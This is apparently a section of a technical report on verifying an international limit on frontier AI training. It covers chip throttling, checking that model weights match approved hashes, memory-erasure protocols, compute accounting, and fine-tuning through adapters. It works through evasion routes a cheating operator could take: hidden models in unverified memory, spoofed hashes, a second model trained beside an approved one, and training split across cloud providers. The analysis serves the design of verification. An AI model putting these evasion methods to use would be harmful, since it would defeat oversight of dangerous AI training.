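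A restriction could also be adjustable. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an A100 with controls that limit parts of its memory system while it runs. They wanted to slow down an AI system that had become dangerous without shutting off everything else on the chip. The effects depended strongly on the phase of inference:

| Change to the chip's shared cache | Effect on prefill | Effect on decode |
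|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the normal capacity | 80% slower | Negligible |
| Eight times the normal delay | Negligible | 80% slower |

The cache is fast on-chip memory that holds data for reuse. Prefill reuses data many times, so a small cache forces the chip to fetch it repeatedly from slower memory. Decode reuses little data, but it does too little arithmetic to keep the chip busy during longer delays.

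Ma and colleagues did not simulate training. The large matrix multiplications in training resemble those in prefill, so a smaller cache would probably slow both training and prefill but not decode. Even if training speed fell by 80 percent, training would take only five times as long. The 100,000-chip data center in the first table would then reach the draft treaty's Strict Threshold in 14 hours instead of 2.8.

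The controls would need very little circuitry, and performance would settle within 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. Ma and colleagues suggest triggering the controls with a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority, and they assume that nobody can alter the chip. Rahman and Tajdari propose connecting their classifier to restrictions of this kind, so that the hardware would automatically slow any job identified as training. They cite an anonymous paper titled *Differential architecture* for the restrictions, which they describe as limiting the performance of targeted applications. They list the paper as forthcoming at ISCA, but the conference's program from May contains no paper with that title.

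O'Gara and colleagues describe a broader restriction called offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid license. Petrie and Aarne suggest issuing new licenses only after auditors receive evidence that the chip followed the rules. Withholding a license would penalize a violation, but auditors would still need one of the other methods to get evidence of what the chip had done.

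All fixed restrictions depend on training and inference staying distinct for as long as the chips are in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may become unreliable as models gain more ability from computation at inference time and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. The parties can revise a classifier or an approved list within weeks, but a chip designed around today's training methods may stay in service for years.

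### Installed chips and new silicon

The methods range from features that chips already have to designs that would require new chips. Petrie and Aarne expect software and firmware changes to be the fastest to deploy, but these rely on whatever physical security the chips already have.

| Approach | What it could provide | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Features on current Nvidia data-center chips | Secure boot, attestation of firmware and driver, unsigned telemetry | Physical attacks, and trust in the manufacturer's keys |
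| New firmware | Signed telemetry or licensing | The manufacturer has to write or sign it |
| Equipment added to existing machines | A guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure | The operator may separate it from the chip |
| New chips | Built-in guarantee processors, openly vetted security, or limits on training | Years of design, production and replacement |

Added equipment could use an expansion slot in the server. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read the AI chip's memory directly, which might allow a guarantee processor to inspect the weights. But a sophisticated operator might falsify the data on its way to the device. Nvidia's current form of confidential computing also blocks this access, so the verifier could not use both without changes.

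Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee processors ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers planned for the rest of the decade. They considered an added cost of 1 to 2 percent acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level political support.

They estimate that the switch to processors built into the AI chips themselves would take 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work: one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful for frontier development. If manufacturers started in late 2026, the switch would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

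Even that estimate may be too optimistic for a moratorium, because it assumes that companies keep buying new chips at the recent pace, and a ban on frontier training could reduce demand. It also assumes that old chips are harmless once they fall behind the frontier, but a small share of a large data center's H100s could still exceed the draft treaty's Strict Threshold. An agreement with a limit that low would need another way to monitor chips already installed, or would have to require their owners to retire them.

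## Checking that model weights stay unchanged

A verifier that cannot wait for new chips can check the model weights on the chips already installed. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, so if the weights in use always match an approved copy, the operator cannot have kept any new learning in them. In the one-weight model above, a single update moved the weight from 2 to 2.18. Comparing the weight with its approved value of 2 would reveal the change, whether it came from gradients or from random trial and error. The verifier does not have to recognize training as it happens, but it must be sure that the weights it checks are the ones the chips actually use.

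### Admitting only approved weights

The simplest check happens when weights are loaded. When the agreement takes effect, operators register their existing models, and the verifier puts a hash of each model's weights on an approved list. From then on, large files can enter a pod only through a server the verifier controls. The server stores the incoming weights, hashes them, and passes them on only if the hash is on the list. It must pass on the same copy it hashed, because otherwise the operator could submit approved weights for the check and load different ones. Over a normal data-center connection of 400 gigabits per second, R1's 671 GB would take about 13 seconds to reach the pod.

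A list of hashes does not reveal any model, but the server handles the weights themselves, so the operator will want it protected against leaks in the same way as the machines in Cankaya's audit room. A hash identifies a file but does not show how the operator made it, so operators who could add entries freely could register a newly trained model. The list therefore has to close on an agreed date, after which operators can add only models and adapters that the parties have approved.

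### Recording conversions

Operators rarely run a model in the exact form its developer saved, and any change to the file changes its hash. Suppose a model contains a matrix of four weights, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. One program stores the matrix row by row as 1, 2, 3, 4, and another stores it column by column as 1, 3, 2, 4. Both files describe the same model, but their hashes differ. If the operator splits the columns between two chips (sharding), one chip holds 1 and 3, the other holds 2 and 4, and neither piece has the same hash as the whole.

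Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which changes its value. If weights can only be multiples of 0.25, for example, 2.18 becomes 2.25. The verifier cannot recover 2.18 from 2.25, so it has to start from the approved original and repeat the conversion. It also needs the converted weights for exact reruns, because Cankaya's method requires the quantized form that the operator deployed.

| Conversion | Effect on the weights | What the operator has to record |
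|---|---|---|
| New file format | Same numbers, stored differently | The conversion program and its settings |
| Sharding | Same numbers, in separate pieces | Which part of each matrix goes to which chip |
| Quantization | Rounded numbers | The method, settings and software version, and any sample data used to choose the rounding |

With this record, the verifier can repeat a conversion once on a machine it trusts and add the new hash to the list. It should require an exact match. If it accepted any weight within one rounding step of the original, the operator could choose whether to round each weight up or down and pick the combination that performed best on a new task, which would be a form of training. For R1, this tolerance would allow 671 billion choices between two values, enough to store 84 GB of information.

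A hash tree makes it easier to check a model spread over many chips. The operator cuts the weights into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses such trees to document how a model was trained. The developer signs the root and later reveals only the parts that a verifier asks for. R1's weights would fill about 671,000 blocks of 1 MB, and 20 hashes (640 bytes) would link any one block to the root. The verifier could then check one chip's share of the model without seeing the rest, as long as the blocks match how the operator split the matrices across chips.

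### Checking again during use

A matching hash at loading doesn't show whether the weights are still the same an hour later, because the chips can overwrite them. V3's training updated its weights about every 20 seconds, or about 180 times an hour. An operator could load the approved weights, train them for most of the hour, and restore the originals before the next check.

The checks have to come at times the operator cannot predict. Shavit warns that with a fixed schedule, the operator could swap in false weights just before a check. In his design, the firmware therefore interrupts each chip at random times and hashes the memory that contains the weights. He designed this for training runs but notes that inspectors could check the weights used in inference in a similar way.

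In one of Shavit's examples, each chip records its weights once every ten days on average. A run that reached the draft treaty's Strict Threshold on 1,000 H100s in 12 days would leave about 1,200 records. The interruption for each record could be short, because an H100 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds at full speed. However, hashing may take longer, and other chips may have to wait.

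It is harder to make sure that the reported hash was computed from the weights in the chip's memory. The correct hash is on the approved list, so software under the operator's control could return it without reading the memory. The verifier can prevent this by sending a fresh random number for the chip to hash together with the weights. But the operator could then keep an unmodified copy of the weights on another machine and hash that instead. A signed answer from the chip is only as reliable as the chip's keys. Scher and Thiergart suggest having a guarantee processor compare the chip's memory with the declared job, and they think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

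A memory challenge uses response time to rule out answers drawn from a copy of the weights kept elsewhere. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of the weights and sets a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from another location. According to Cankaya's overview, a server can read its own main memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds. Reading another server's memory takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds even on a fast network, and reading from a very fast solid-state drive takes about 3,000. On a carefully tuned connection, nearly all the random variation in timing stays within 80 nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable.

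The verifier would need few challenges to detect altered weights, because ordinary training changes nearly every block. Even if training had changed only one percent of the blocks, 500 random challenges would have about a 0.7 percent chance of missing every changed block.

But to Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's in this way. The chips in a rack may also be able to read one another's memory so quickly that the device can't tell the chips apart, in which case the verifier would have to treat the rack as a single location. A device on every server would give more precise results but cost much more. Even a perfect challenge would show only that the approved weights are in memory. The chips might still be using other weights to answer users.

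A verifier can get evidence about the weights by rerunning the model's recorded answers, without a device near the memory. Each rerun tests the weights that were in use when the model produced that answer. A very light update might still pass DiFR's looser comparison, and reruns can't test weights that produced no recorded answer.

### Memory that has to change

Rehashing cannot cover a chip's whole memory, because the KV cache changes with every token. The verifier therefore has to know where the weights are, and Shavit points out that this varies between programs. He suggests recording the region the operator declares and a copy of the compiled code on the chip, then checking later that the code does keep the weights there. A more intrusive option is to let chips run only code that a server trusted by the verifier has examined and signed. Deliberately confusing code would be as much of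 an obstacle to these checks as it is to the workload certificates that Baker and colleagues propose.

The verifier could also check parts of the KV cache. Apart from rounding, a conversation's text and the model's weights determine what the cache contains, so the verifier could recompute any block. The operator should be able to say which conversation the block belongs to, and the verifier could rerun that conversation and compare the results. At R1's 70 KB per token, a 1 MB block would hold the results for about 14 tokens. If the block contained part of a hidden model, no conversation would reproduce it.

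Cankaya's overview envisions reruns that would account for the contents of memory as well as network traffic. But the verifier would need a way to take memory snapshots that the operator could not falsify. The overview also lists an unsolved problem, which is how to design a challenge procedure that covers many types of data and still allows mostly normal operation.

### Erasing everything and reloading

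Erasure spares the verifier from having to find a hidden model or interpret the contents of memory. The operator overwrites everything, and the verifier then readmits the approved weights through its server. To confirm the erasure, the two sides could proceed as follows:

1. The verifier sends the operator's machine enough random data to fill its memory, or a short seed from which the machine can calculate the data.
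2. The machine writes the data to every location that it has to erase.
3. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks and checks that each answer is correct and arrives before a deadline.
4. If the machine passes, it reloads the approved software and weights.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that uses five percent of its memory for something else will be missing five percent of the blocks. It would pass all 100 challenges only about 0.6 percent of the time.

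Perito and Tsudik introduced this kind of protocol in 2010, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). It was originally meant to clear malicious software from small devices, such as networked sensors. Until 2019, all software-only protocols of this kind assumed that the device could communicate only with the verifier, because an outside helper could otherwise store the random data for it.

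Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) weakened this assumption in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. They allowed for a helper, provided it is too far away for its answers to arrive by the deadline, and proved their protocols secure under this condition.

One protocol sends the machine a seed instead of the full amount of random data. The machine uses the seed to calculate a chain of hashes, called labels, each of which depends on earlier ones. If it discards a label to make room for hidden data, it has to recalculate many others to recover that label. The protocol arranges these dependencies so that the recalculation takes longer than the deadline allows.

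### Amodo Design's first test

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* applies this protocol to AI hardware. The engineers began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. They erased all of an attached drive and more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of memory. The remaining memory had to hold the operating system, which crashes if the erasure program overwrites it. They therefore reduced the operating system to little more than the erasure needed. A machine would reinstall its normal software afterward.

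Amodo then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. It assumed that a cheating operator would have one millisecond to reconstruct a missing label. The server's main processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so Amodo arranged the labels to require at least 65,536 hashes each. Only labels that are this hard to recalculate count toward the erasure. To fill 130 GB with them as a single unit, the processor would have to calculate about 2,000 labels for every one it kept, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections reduced the time sharply. Amodo's original results partly overlooked the requirement to use only the hard labels, and it later corrected them.

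From these tests, Amodo estimates that it could erase the memory of one GB200 compute tray, the unit that slides into a server rack, in about 43 minutes. The estimate leaves out the drives, which are much slower. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second slowed to a small fraction of that speed after writing about 12 GB, and filling it took more than an hour and a half. Amodo calculates that filling 15 TB of drives in a GB200 system at that rate could take over 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might be faster.

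An author on an online forum wrote that the test showed a rack takes about 24 hours to erase and still has over 100 TB left unerased, but was not sure they had read the results correctly. Amodo did not erase a GB200 rack, and it extrapolated the 24-hour figure for a single system. It expects less than about 1 GB to remain unerased once the operating system is small enough, although Amodo still has to fit in the software that controls the AI chips.

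A commenter replying to the forum author proposed keeping all drives outside the rack, so that their 100 TB would not need to be erased and the time would fall to Amodo's 43 minutes. That figure would apply to a whole rack only if all the trays could be erased at the same time. Simultaneous erasure would also be necessary to prevent an operator from moving hidden data from one tray to another during the process.

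Without drives, it might also be quicker to send the random data than to calculate it. A rack with 72 GB200 chips has 13.5 TB of chip memory and another 17 TB attached to its main processors, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #B200*. A single 400-gigabit connection could fill that 30.5 TB in about ten minutes. The same transfer would take 68 hours at Lucid Computing's traffic limit of 125 MB per second, so the rack would need an exception, as it does for loading a model.

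The deadline also has to be much shorter than the millisecond in Amodo's calculation, because a millisecond is long enough to fetch a block from another server several hundred times. Otherwise, inspectors have to disconnect the rack from other machines.

### How often to erase

At 43 minutes each, one erasure a day would take up 3 percent of a rack's time, and one every six hours 12 percent. Each erasure would also delete every KV cache, so the operator would have to process current conversations again.

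Erasure doesn't help if the operator has already saved a copy of the weights elsewhere, so its value depends on the traffic limit. At Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB per second, a rack could send out 86 GB in a day, about an eighth of a model the size of R1. At 10 MB per second, it could send out a complete copy in under 19 hours. To continue training after the erasure, the operator would also have to get the copy back in through the server that admits only approved weights.

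### How much could stay hidden

Any memory that the erasure or the challenges miss could hold a model from one check to the next. The table applies this to the 13.5 TB of chip memory in Lucid's example rack. A stored copy needs one byte per parameter at 8 bits, or half a byte at 4 bits. The last column uses the 13 bytes per parameter that DeepSeek needed to train V3 and leaves out the memory for intermediate results.

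| Unverified share | Memory | Largest copy at 8 bits | Largest copy at 4 bits | Largest model in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.5 GB | 13.5 billion parameters | 27 billion | 1 billion |
| 1% | 135 GB | 135 billion | 270 billion | 10 billion |
| 5% | 675 GB | 675 billion | 1.35 trillion | 52 billion |
| 10% | 1.35 TB | 1.35 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 104 billion |

A full copy of a model the size of R1 would take up 5 percent of the rack's memory at 8 bits per weight, or 2.5 percent at 4 bits. The operator could save space by storing only the differences from the approved weights. With Covenant's compression, one round of changes to such a model would take up about 18 GB, or 0.13 percent of the memory. But one round covers only 30 training steps. Over a long run, changes would accumulate in nearly all the weights, and storing them would take much more space.

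As with reruns, about 3,000 random challenges would very probably expose hidden data that takes up as little as 0.1 percent of the memory. Challenges would not detect data hidden in the 1 GB that Amodo expects to leave unerased, but that space could hold only a small model.

The memory attached to the main processors is a bigger risk if the verifier checks only the AI chips, because its 17 TB could hold almost two copies of V3's training state. Newer hardware also has more chip memory, which makes each percentage point of it more useful to a cheating operator. Lenovo lists a 72-chip rack with 20.7 TB of chip memory, and a copy of R1 would take up only 3.2 percent of it.

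### A second model beside the approved one

Even if the approved weights pass every check, the operator may be training another model in the same rack. In the 13.5 TB example, R1's weights and a full training state for a model of the same size would together occupy about 9.4 TB. Training's intermediate results would take some of the remaining 4.1 TB, which could otherwise hold the KV cache for nearly 59 million tokens of conversation. The rack could keep answering users with unaltered weights, so rehashes, memory challenges and reruns of those answers would detect no change to the approved model.

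Erasure would destroy the second model, but only at the end of each interval. At the speed Lucid assumes, the rack could perform about 2.5 × 10²² training operations in a day, more than twice the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold. To detect that training in progress, the verifier would have to explain the changing parts of memory or show that the declared work leaves too little computing capacity to train a second model.

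## Accounting for all the computing capacity

An operator can train a second model beside an approved one only if the declared work leaves spare computing capacity. If a verifier can show that declared jobs used nearly all of the chips' capacity, it can rule out any large undeclared training run without recognizing one. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator proves what work the chips did, and the verifier subtracts that work from the cluster's total capacity. The remainder is the most computing that could have gone into a violation.

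*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes accounting for computing capacity with signed receipts. These would show how many operations each job used and that the job did not contribute to a forbidden run, without revealing the job itself. An operator that runs only scientific simulations could combine a month's receipts to show that its chips did no AI work.

### Declared work as a share of capacity

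For a cluster that serves a language model, the basic calculation is:

share accounted for = (declared tokens × operations per token) ÷ (peak operations per second × seconds)

Suppose a rack has 72 chips as fast as an H100, each with a peak of 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. In a day, the rack could in theory perform 1.24 × 10²² operations. The operator declares that it processed 20 billion tokens with R1, at 74 billion operations per token. That comes to 1.48 × 10²¹ operations, or 12 percent of the rack's theoretical maximum.

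The other 88 percent is not evidence of cheating, because chips spend much of decode waiting for memory and no real job runs at peak speed throughout. The verifier needs to know how many hours the declared work took, which depends on the speed the rack reached while serving. That speed varies with the software, prompt length and the number of users in each batch. The table shows the hours left over at four possible speeds, and how much training the rack could do in those hours at half its peak speed.

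| Speed while serving, as a share of peak | Hours needed for the declared work | Hours unexplained | Training possible per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 23.8 | 0.2 | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 15% | 19.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 20% | 14.3 | 9.7 | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 30% | 9.5 | 14.5 | 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

An accurate record of 20 billion tokens is consistent with all four rows. If the true speed were 20 percent, a hundred such racks training together during their unused hours would reach the draft treaty's Strict Threshold in about four days.

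The number of operations per token is uncertain too. The figure of 74 billion covers only the multiplications by R1's weights, so it is too low for long conversations, where the model also compares each token with many earlier ones. It is too high for tokens whose results are already in the KV cache, because the chips don't process those again. An operator who counted cached tokens as new work would overstate how busy the rack was.

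A declaration can also leave out real work. Scher and Thiergart describe a permitted training run that discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. The operator might declare 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the computing would then be unexplained even if the operator were honest, and a dishonest operator could falsely attribute undeclared work to recomputation.

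A chip can do more computation in its spare hours than their length suggests if it switches to a faster number format. Kimpson and colleagues note that an A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit. If the declared work uses 16-bit arithmetic and takes half the day, the chip could perform as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could 16-bit operations in a full day.

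### Measuring what declared jobs cost

A verifier can measure the speed instead of assuming it. When it reruns a random sample of jobs to check their outputs, it can also record how much chip time the jobs take, then scale that up to all the declared jobs.

In the example, 20 billion tokens would make about 3.3 million conversations of 6,000 tokens each. If the sampled conversations take an average of 1.5 chip-seconds, the full set would need 5 million chip-seconds. The rack has 6.2 million in a day, so the declared work accounts for about 80 percent of its capacity and leaves about 20 percent unexplained. If the standard deviation of chip time per conversation is as large as the average, rerunning 3,000 conversations would put the unexplained share between about 17 and 22 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

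A larger error could come from rerunning the jobs under the wrong conditions. A chip that serves 100 users together fetches each weight from memory once for all of them, so a conversation rerun alone takes far more chip time than its share of the original batch. The verifier would then overestimate the chip time used for inference, which could hide hours of training. To avoid this, the verifier has to rerun the operator's original batches in full, on the same type of chip.

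Exact reruns can help confirm those conditions, because rounding often depends on batch size and software. Cankaya suggests the verifier could use this evidence to simulate how heavily the declared work occupied the chips' arithmetic units, memory and memory connections. The verifier would then compare the simulation with the number of tokens the cluster produced. However, Cankaya's overview cites no published test and refers to work by others that has yet to appear. Scher and Thiergart had rated compute accounting as moderately feasible within a year.

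Even a perfect measurement would show gaps in use that have innocent causes, since operators keep spare chips for busy periods and demand falls while users sleep. A verifier may know that a rack was free for five hours but have no evidence of what ran on it in that time.

### Occupying idle chips and memory

The operator could switch off racks it does not need, which a power meter can confirm. It could also fill quiet hours with non-urgent inference that the verifier can sample and rerun. If a rack has to stay ready for users, the verifier can require it to run a proof of work while idle, which is a calculation whose only use is to show that the chip performed it. The verifier supplies new random numbers each time, and the number of correct answers shows how much work the chips did.

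The calculation has to occupy the circuits that training would use. Matrix multiplication is therefore a better choice than hash searching, which a chip can do on its general-purpose units while its matrix circuits are idle. Matrix multiplication is the closest to real training of the tasks that Monfared and colleagues describe.

A proof of work establishes only the minimum amount of work the chips did, so the verifier also has to know the maximum they could do. Suppose the verifier believes the best possible program runs at 70 percent of peak speed, but the operator has written one that runs at 80 percent. The operator could then finish the assigned work with an eighth of the time to spare. Kimpson and colleagues point out that schemes using valuable calculations instead of puzzles have a similar limit, because they establish only a lower bound on the declared work.

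The extra electricity could be substantial. Meta's 150 MW data center, described earlier, uses about 1.8 kilowatts for each of its 83,000 chips, so a rack of 72 would use about 130 kilowatts. Filling idle time equal to 20 percent of a day would take about 620 kilowatt-hours per rack and 720 megawatt-hours for the whole site. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about $58,000 a day for the site. The added cost would be lower because idle chips also draw power.

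A proof of memory needs less energy. The operator fills unused memory with random data, and the verifier challenges the rack to return parts of it, as in the erasure tests. In a rack with 13.5 TB of chip memory, R1's weights and a 5 TB KV cache would leave about 7.8 TB to fill. Filling it would leave no room for a large training state, but the chips would still have spare computing capacity, so a small model could train in any memory the check missed. The rack would also have to delete some of the random data whenever more users arrived and refill the space when they left, which could interfere with normal service.

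Cankaya describes an existing system, SAGE, that combines both ideas on one chip. Its checksum program occupies all of the chip's processing units and their fastest storage, while a protected program on the host computer times the answer. Intel's SGX protects that program, so a verifier who distrusts Intel or fears physical attacks could not rely on it.

The theory is also incomplete. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a forum post, models a check in which the verifier's random numbers alter the permitted calculation enough to make it verifiable. Under its first definition of a secure "memory exhaustion protocol", the verifier would detect any other calculation at any point during the check. The post calls that definition somewhat too restrictive and says researchers should first find out whether suitable calculations exist at all. Scher and Thiergart estimated that proof-of-work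 methods for common uses of AI chips would take two to six years to develop.

### The pace of training that remains

Accounting covers only chips that the verifier knows about. If *u* is the share of all computing power that remains unmonitored, and checks slow training on the monitored chips by a factor of *S*, the remaining pace of training is:

*u* + (1 − *u*) / *S*

A result of 1 would mean training continued as fast as if every chip were free to do it. The unmonitored chips contribute *u* because nothing slows them down. The world's other chips contribute their share divided by *S*.

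| Unmonitored share (*u*) | Pace if *S* = 10 | Pace if *S* = 1,000 | Greatest possible slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 times |
| 1.4% | 11.3% | 1.5% | 71 times |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.1% | 20 times |

If checks slow training on monitored chips tenfold, those chips still do most of the remaining training, so finding more hidden chips would achieve little. If the slowdown is a thousandfold and 5 percent of chips are hidden, almost all the remaining training happens at hidden sites, and better checks at declared sites would make hardly any difference.

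The first two values of *u* come from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and describes a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A comment on the group's follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*, quotes the plan's 80 percent confidence interval for the share of the world's AI computing that could be secretly diverted as 0.1 to 1.4 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

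Under Plan A, traced chips would operate at licensed and audited "whitesites". To restrict these chips to inference, the plan combines several of the methods already described:

- Operators remove the fast backend cables between racks, and the verifier limits traffic on the remaining network.
- Racks run only approved weights and inference code.
- Taps record the traffic, and the verifier reruns a sample of it.
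- Periodic erasure removes anything a rack has accumulated since the last check.

The combination makes sense because each method covers a gap in another. For example, erasure relies on the traffic limits, and reruns restrict what the operator can hide in the remaining traffic. But the full combination is untested, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology is one to two years from being ready.

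The group's estimate of hidden computing is its own judgment about an agreement that does not exist. An author on an online forum used an estimate of 5 percent, citing a median error of about 15 percent in intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military assets. The author concluded that training would hardly slow unless the verifier accounted for more than 95 percent of the computing on monitored chips, or met similarly strict limits on stored data or hidden traffic. In a later note, the author was more hopeful, calling such measures feasible at short notice and expecting prototypes of some within months. Power measurements alone would fall far short of the 95 percent target. In Kimpson and colleagues' most restricted case, power measurements combined with reruns of the declared work still left room for hidden work equal to 5.9 percent of capacity.

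Hiding even a small percentage of computing capacity can also allow a lot of training. Google alone had the equivalent of roughly three million H100s in late 2025, and 0.1 percent of that would equal 3,000 H100s. At the speed assumed for the draft treaty, they would reach the Strict Threshold in about four days. The share of a country's own computing that it hides may also be larger than the global percentage. If a country owned a fifth of the world's AI computing and hid 1.4 percent of the world total, it would be hiding 7 percent of its own.

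### Training divided among providers

A customer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that no single company sees a job above the limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this with splitting a large bank transfer to avoid a reporting rule. They consider jobs that each pick up where the last one stopped, jobs that run side by side and exchange updates, and jobs disguised as other work.

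Under one proposal, providers would record each job's total operations, its operations per second and the traffic between its machines, and set a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds would count as training, and a job above one or two would count as possible training. Software would then add up the operations in each customer's flagged jobs, including parallel jobs that exchange enough data. For example, ten successive jobs of 10²⁵ operations each would total 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order that has since been revoked.

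Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. They accept many false alarms because missing a dangerous job is worse than inspecting a harmless one. They defend their method by reasoning about possible evasions, and did not test it on real cloud records.

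The method would be much less selective under the draft treaty. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold low enough that a frontier training run below it would take at least three years. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, about 11 H100s would be enough to exceed that speed, so nearly every commercial AI service would need further inspection.

The one failure case they acknowledge is parallel training that exchanges almost no data. They thought this unlikely to work at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite used only four servers with eight chips each and models of up to about a billion parameters. Covenant has since trained a 72-billion-parameter model with up to 20 participants at a time. Each participant uploaded compressed updates at an average of about 1.6 MB per second, close to the 1.4 MB per second of text estimated for a 72-chip rack serving R1. But each participant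 also had to download everyone else's updates, at about 30 MB per second, which should still stand out at a site that handles only text.

All of this depends on records from providers that want to enforce the rule. If a state controls the providers, it can falsify the customers' identities and the job records, so a foreign verifier would need its own evidence from each site.

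## Fine-tuning, adapters and models that learn in use

Accounting for capacity works best against large training runs, but much of the training that customers want is very small. Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model to 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which one H100 could do in under three minutes at the speed assumed for the draft treaty. Companies run such jobs to teach a model their product names or their way of answering customers. The same techniques can make a model considerably better at mathematics or programming, so an agreement has to specify which uses it permits.

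### What remains afterwards

An operator can change a model's behavior without training it, or train it while leaving its original weights unchanged. The table orders the methods by what remains after a job ends.

| Method | What remains | Does training produce it? | Do the original weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and retrieved documents | Nothing in the model | No | No |
| Saved notes | Text that the model reads in later sessions | No | No |
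| Stored KV cache | Intermediate results for text already read | No | No |
| Trained prefix | Numbers that stand in for the first entries of a KV cache | Yes | No |
| Adapter | A set of added weights | Yes | No |
| Full fine-tuning | A new version of the whole model | Yes | Yes |
| Continual learning | Weights that keep changing as people use the model | Yes | Usually |

Saved notes can make an AI agent more useful over time, for instance by recording which repairs failed on a company's software. But they are only text, which the model reads as it reads a prompt. If the operator records the notes as part of each job's input, the verifier can rerun the job with the approved weights. The verifier can also recompute a stored KV cache from the text.

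A trained prefix looks like a KV cache in memory. Each cache entry normally comes from a token of text, but with a trained prefix, gradient descent adjusts the first entries directly until the model does better at some task. A prefix of 100 entries for R1 would take about 7 MB, and the hash of R1's weights would still match the approved list. The cache check described earlier could expose the prefix. Whether the prefix breaks a ban on changing a model's parameters depends on whether the agreement counts added numbers as parameters.

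### How an adapter works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the commonest way of training an adapter, raises the same question on a larger scale. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula as:

*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*

*W* is one of the model's original weight matrices and stays fixed, and γ is a constant. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, two much smaller matrices. In the one-weight model above, an ordinary update moved the weight from 2 to 2.18. An adapter would leave the weight at 2 and learn the extra 0.18 separately. The chip would compute with 2.18, but a hash of the original weight would still match the approved hash.

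Suppose *W* has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, or 49 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has 7,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 7,000 columns. Together they have 112,000 weights, 0.23 percent as many as *W*. A higher rank adds weights, which lets the adapter learn more. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, an adapter covering all the matrices has about 3 million weights at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256. Mixture-of-experts models can need more, because each expert gets its own adapter. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) counts about 8.9 billion adapter weights at rank 64 for a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters.

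Training an adapter requires gradients and running averages only for the adapter's own weights. For a model of R1's size, an adapter with one percent as many weights would need about 87 GB for its weights, gradients and running averages, at DeepSeek's 13 bytes per parameter. Adding the model's fixed weights at one byte each brings the total to about 760 GB plus intermediate results, compared with 8.7 TB for training all the weights. A pod that can serve a model can therefore often train an adapter for it too.

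Traffic between copies of the model falls in the same proportion. The gradients for this adapter are 13.4 GB instead of 1.34 TB, and Covenant's compression would reduce an update to about 180 MB. A pod could send that in 1.5 seconds at Lucid Computing's traffic limit. An operator may still gain little by adding pods, since Thinking Machines found that very large batches sometimes hurt LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning.

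The savings in computation are smaller. The chip can skip the original model's weight gradients, as in some interpretability research, so it performs about four operations per active weight instead of six.

Adapters also weaken the argument from compartmentalized work, which depends on the training state being too large to pass between jobs. The training state of the rank-1 adapter for the Llama model is only about 39 MB. If a job's inputs and outputs could each be as large as 1 GB, an operator could pass this state from one small job to the next within those limits. Adapter training mixed with inference was also the hardest case for the power-based classifiers.

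### Many adapters on one server

Adapters for the same base model are separate files, so an operator can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each customer's requests. Punica, a research system from 2023, was designed for this. According to Thinking Machines, the serving programs vLLM and SGLang now also support this way of serving adapters, and can answer requests for several adapters in the same batch.

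If an operator has more adapters than its chips can hold, it loads each one when a request needs it and removes it later. At two bytes per weight, the Llama adapters take 6 MB at rank 1 and 1.4 GB at rank 256. Even the larger one would reach a pod in 11 seconds at Lucid's limit. New weights would therefore enter and leave memory all day at a compliant site, and the verifier would have to check each adapter's hash when it arrives.

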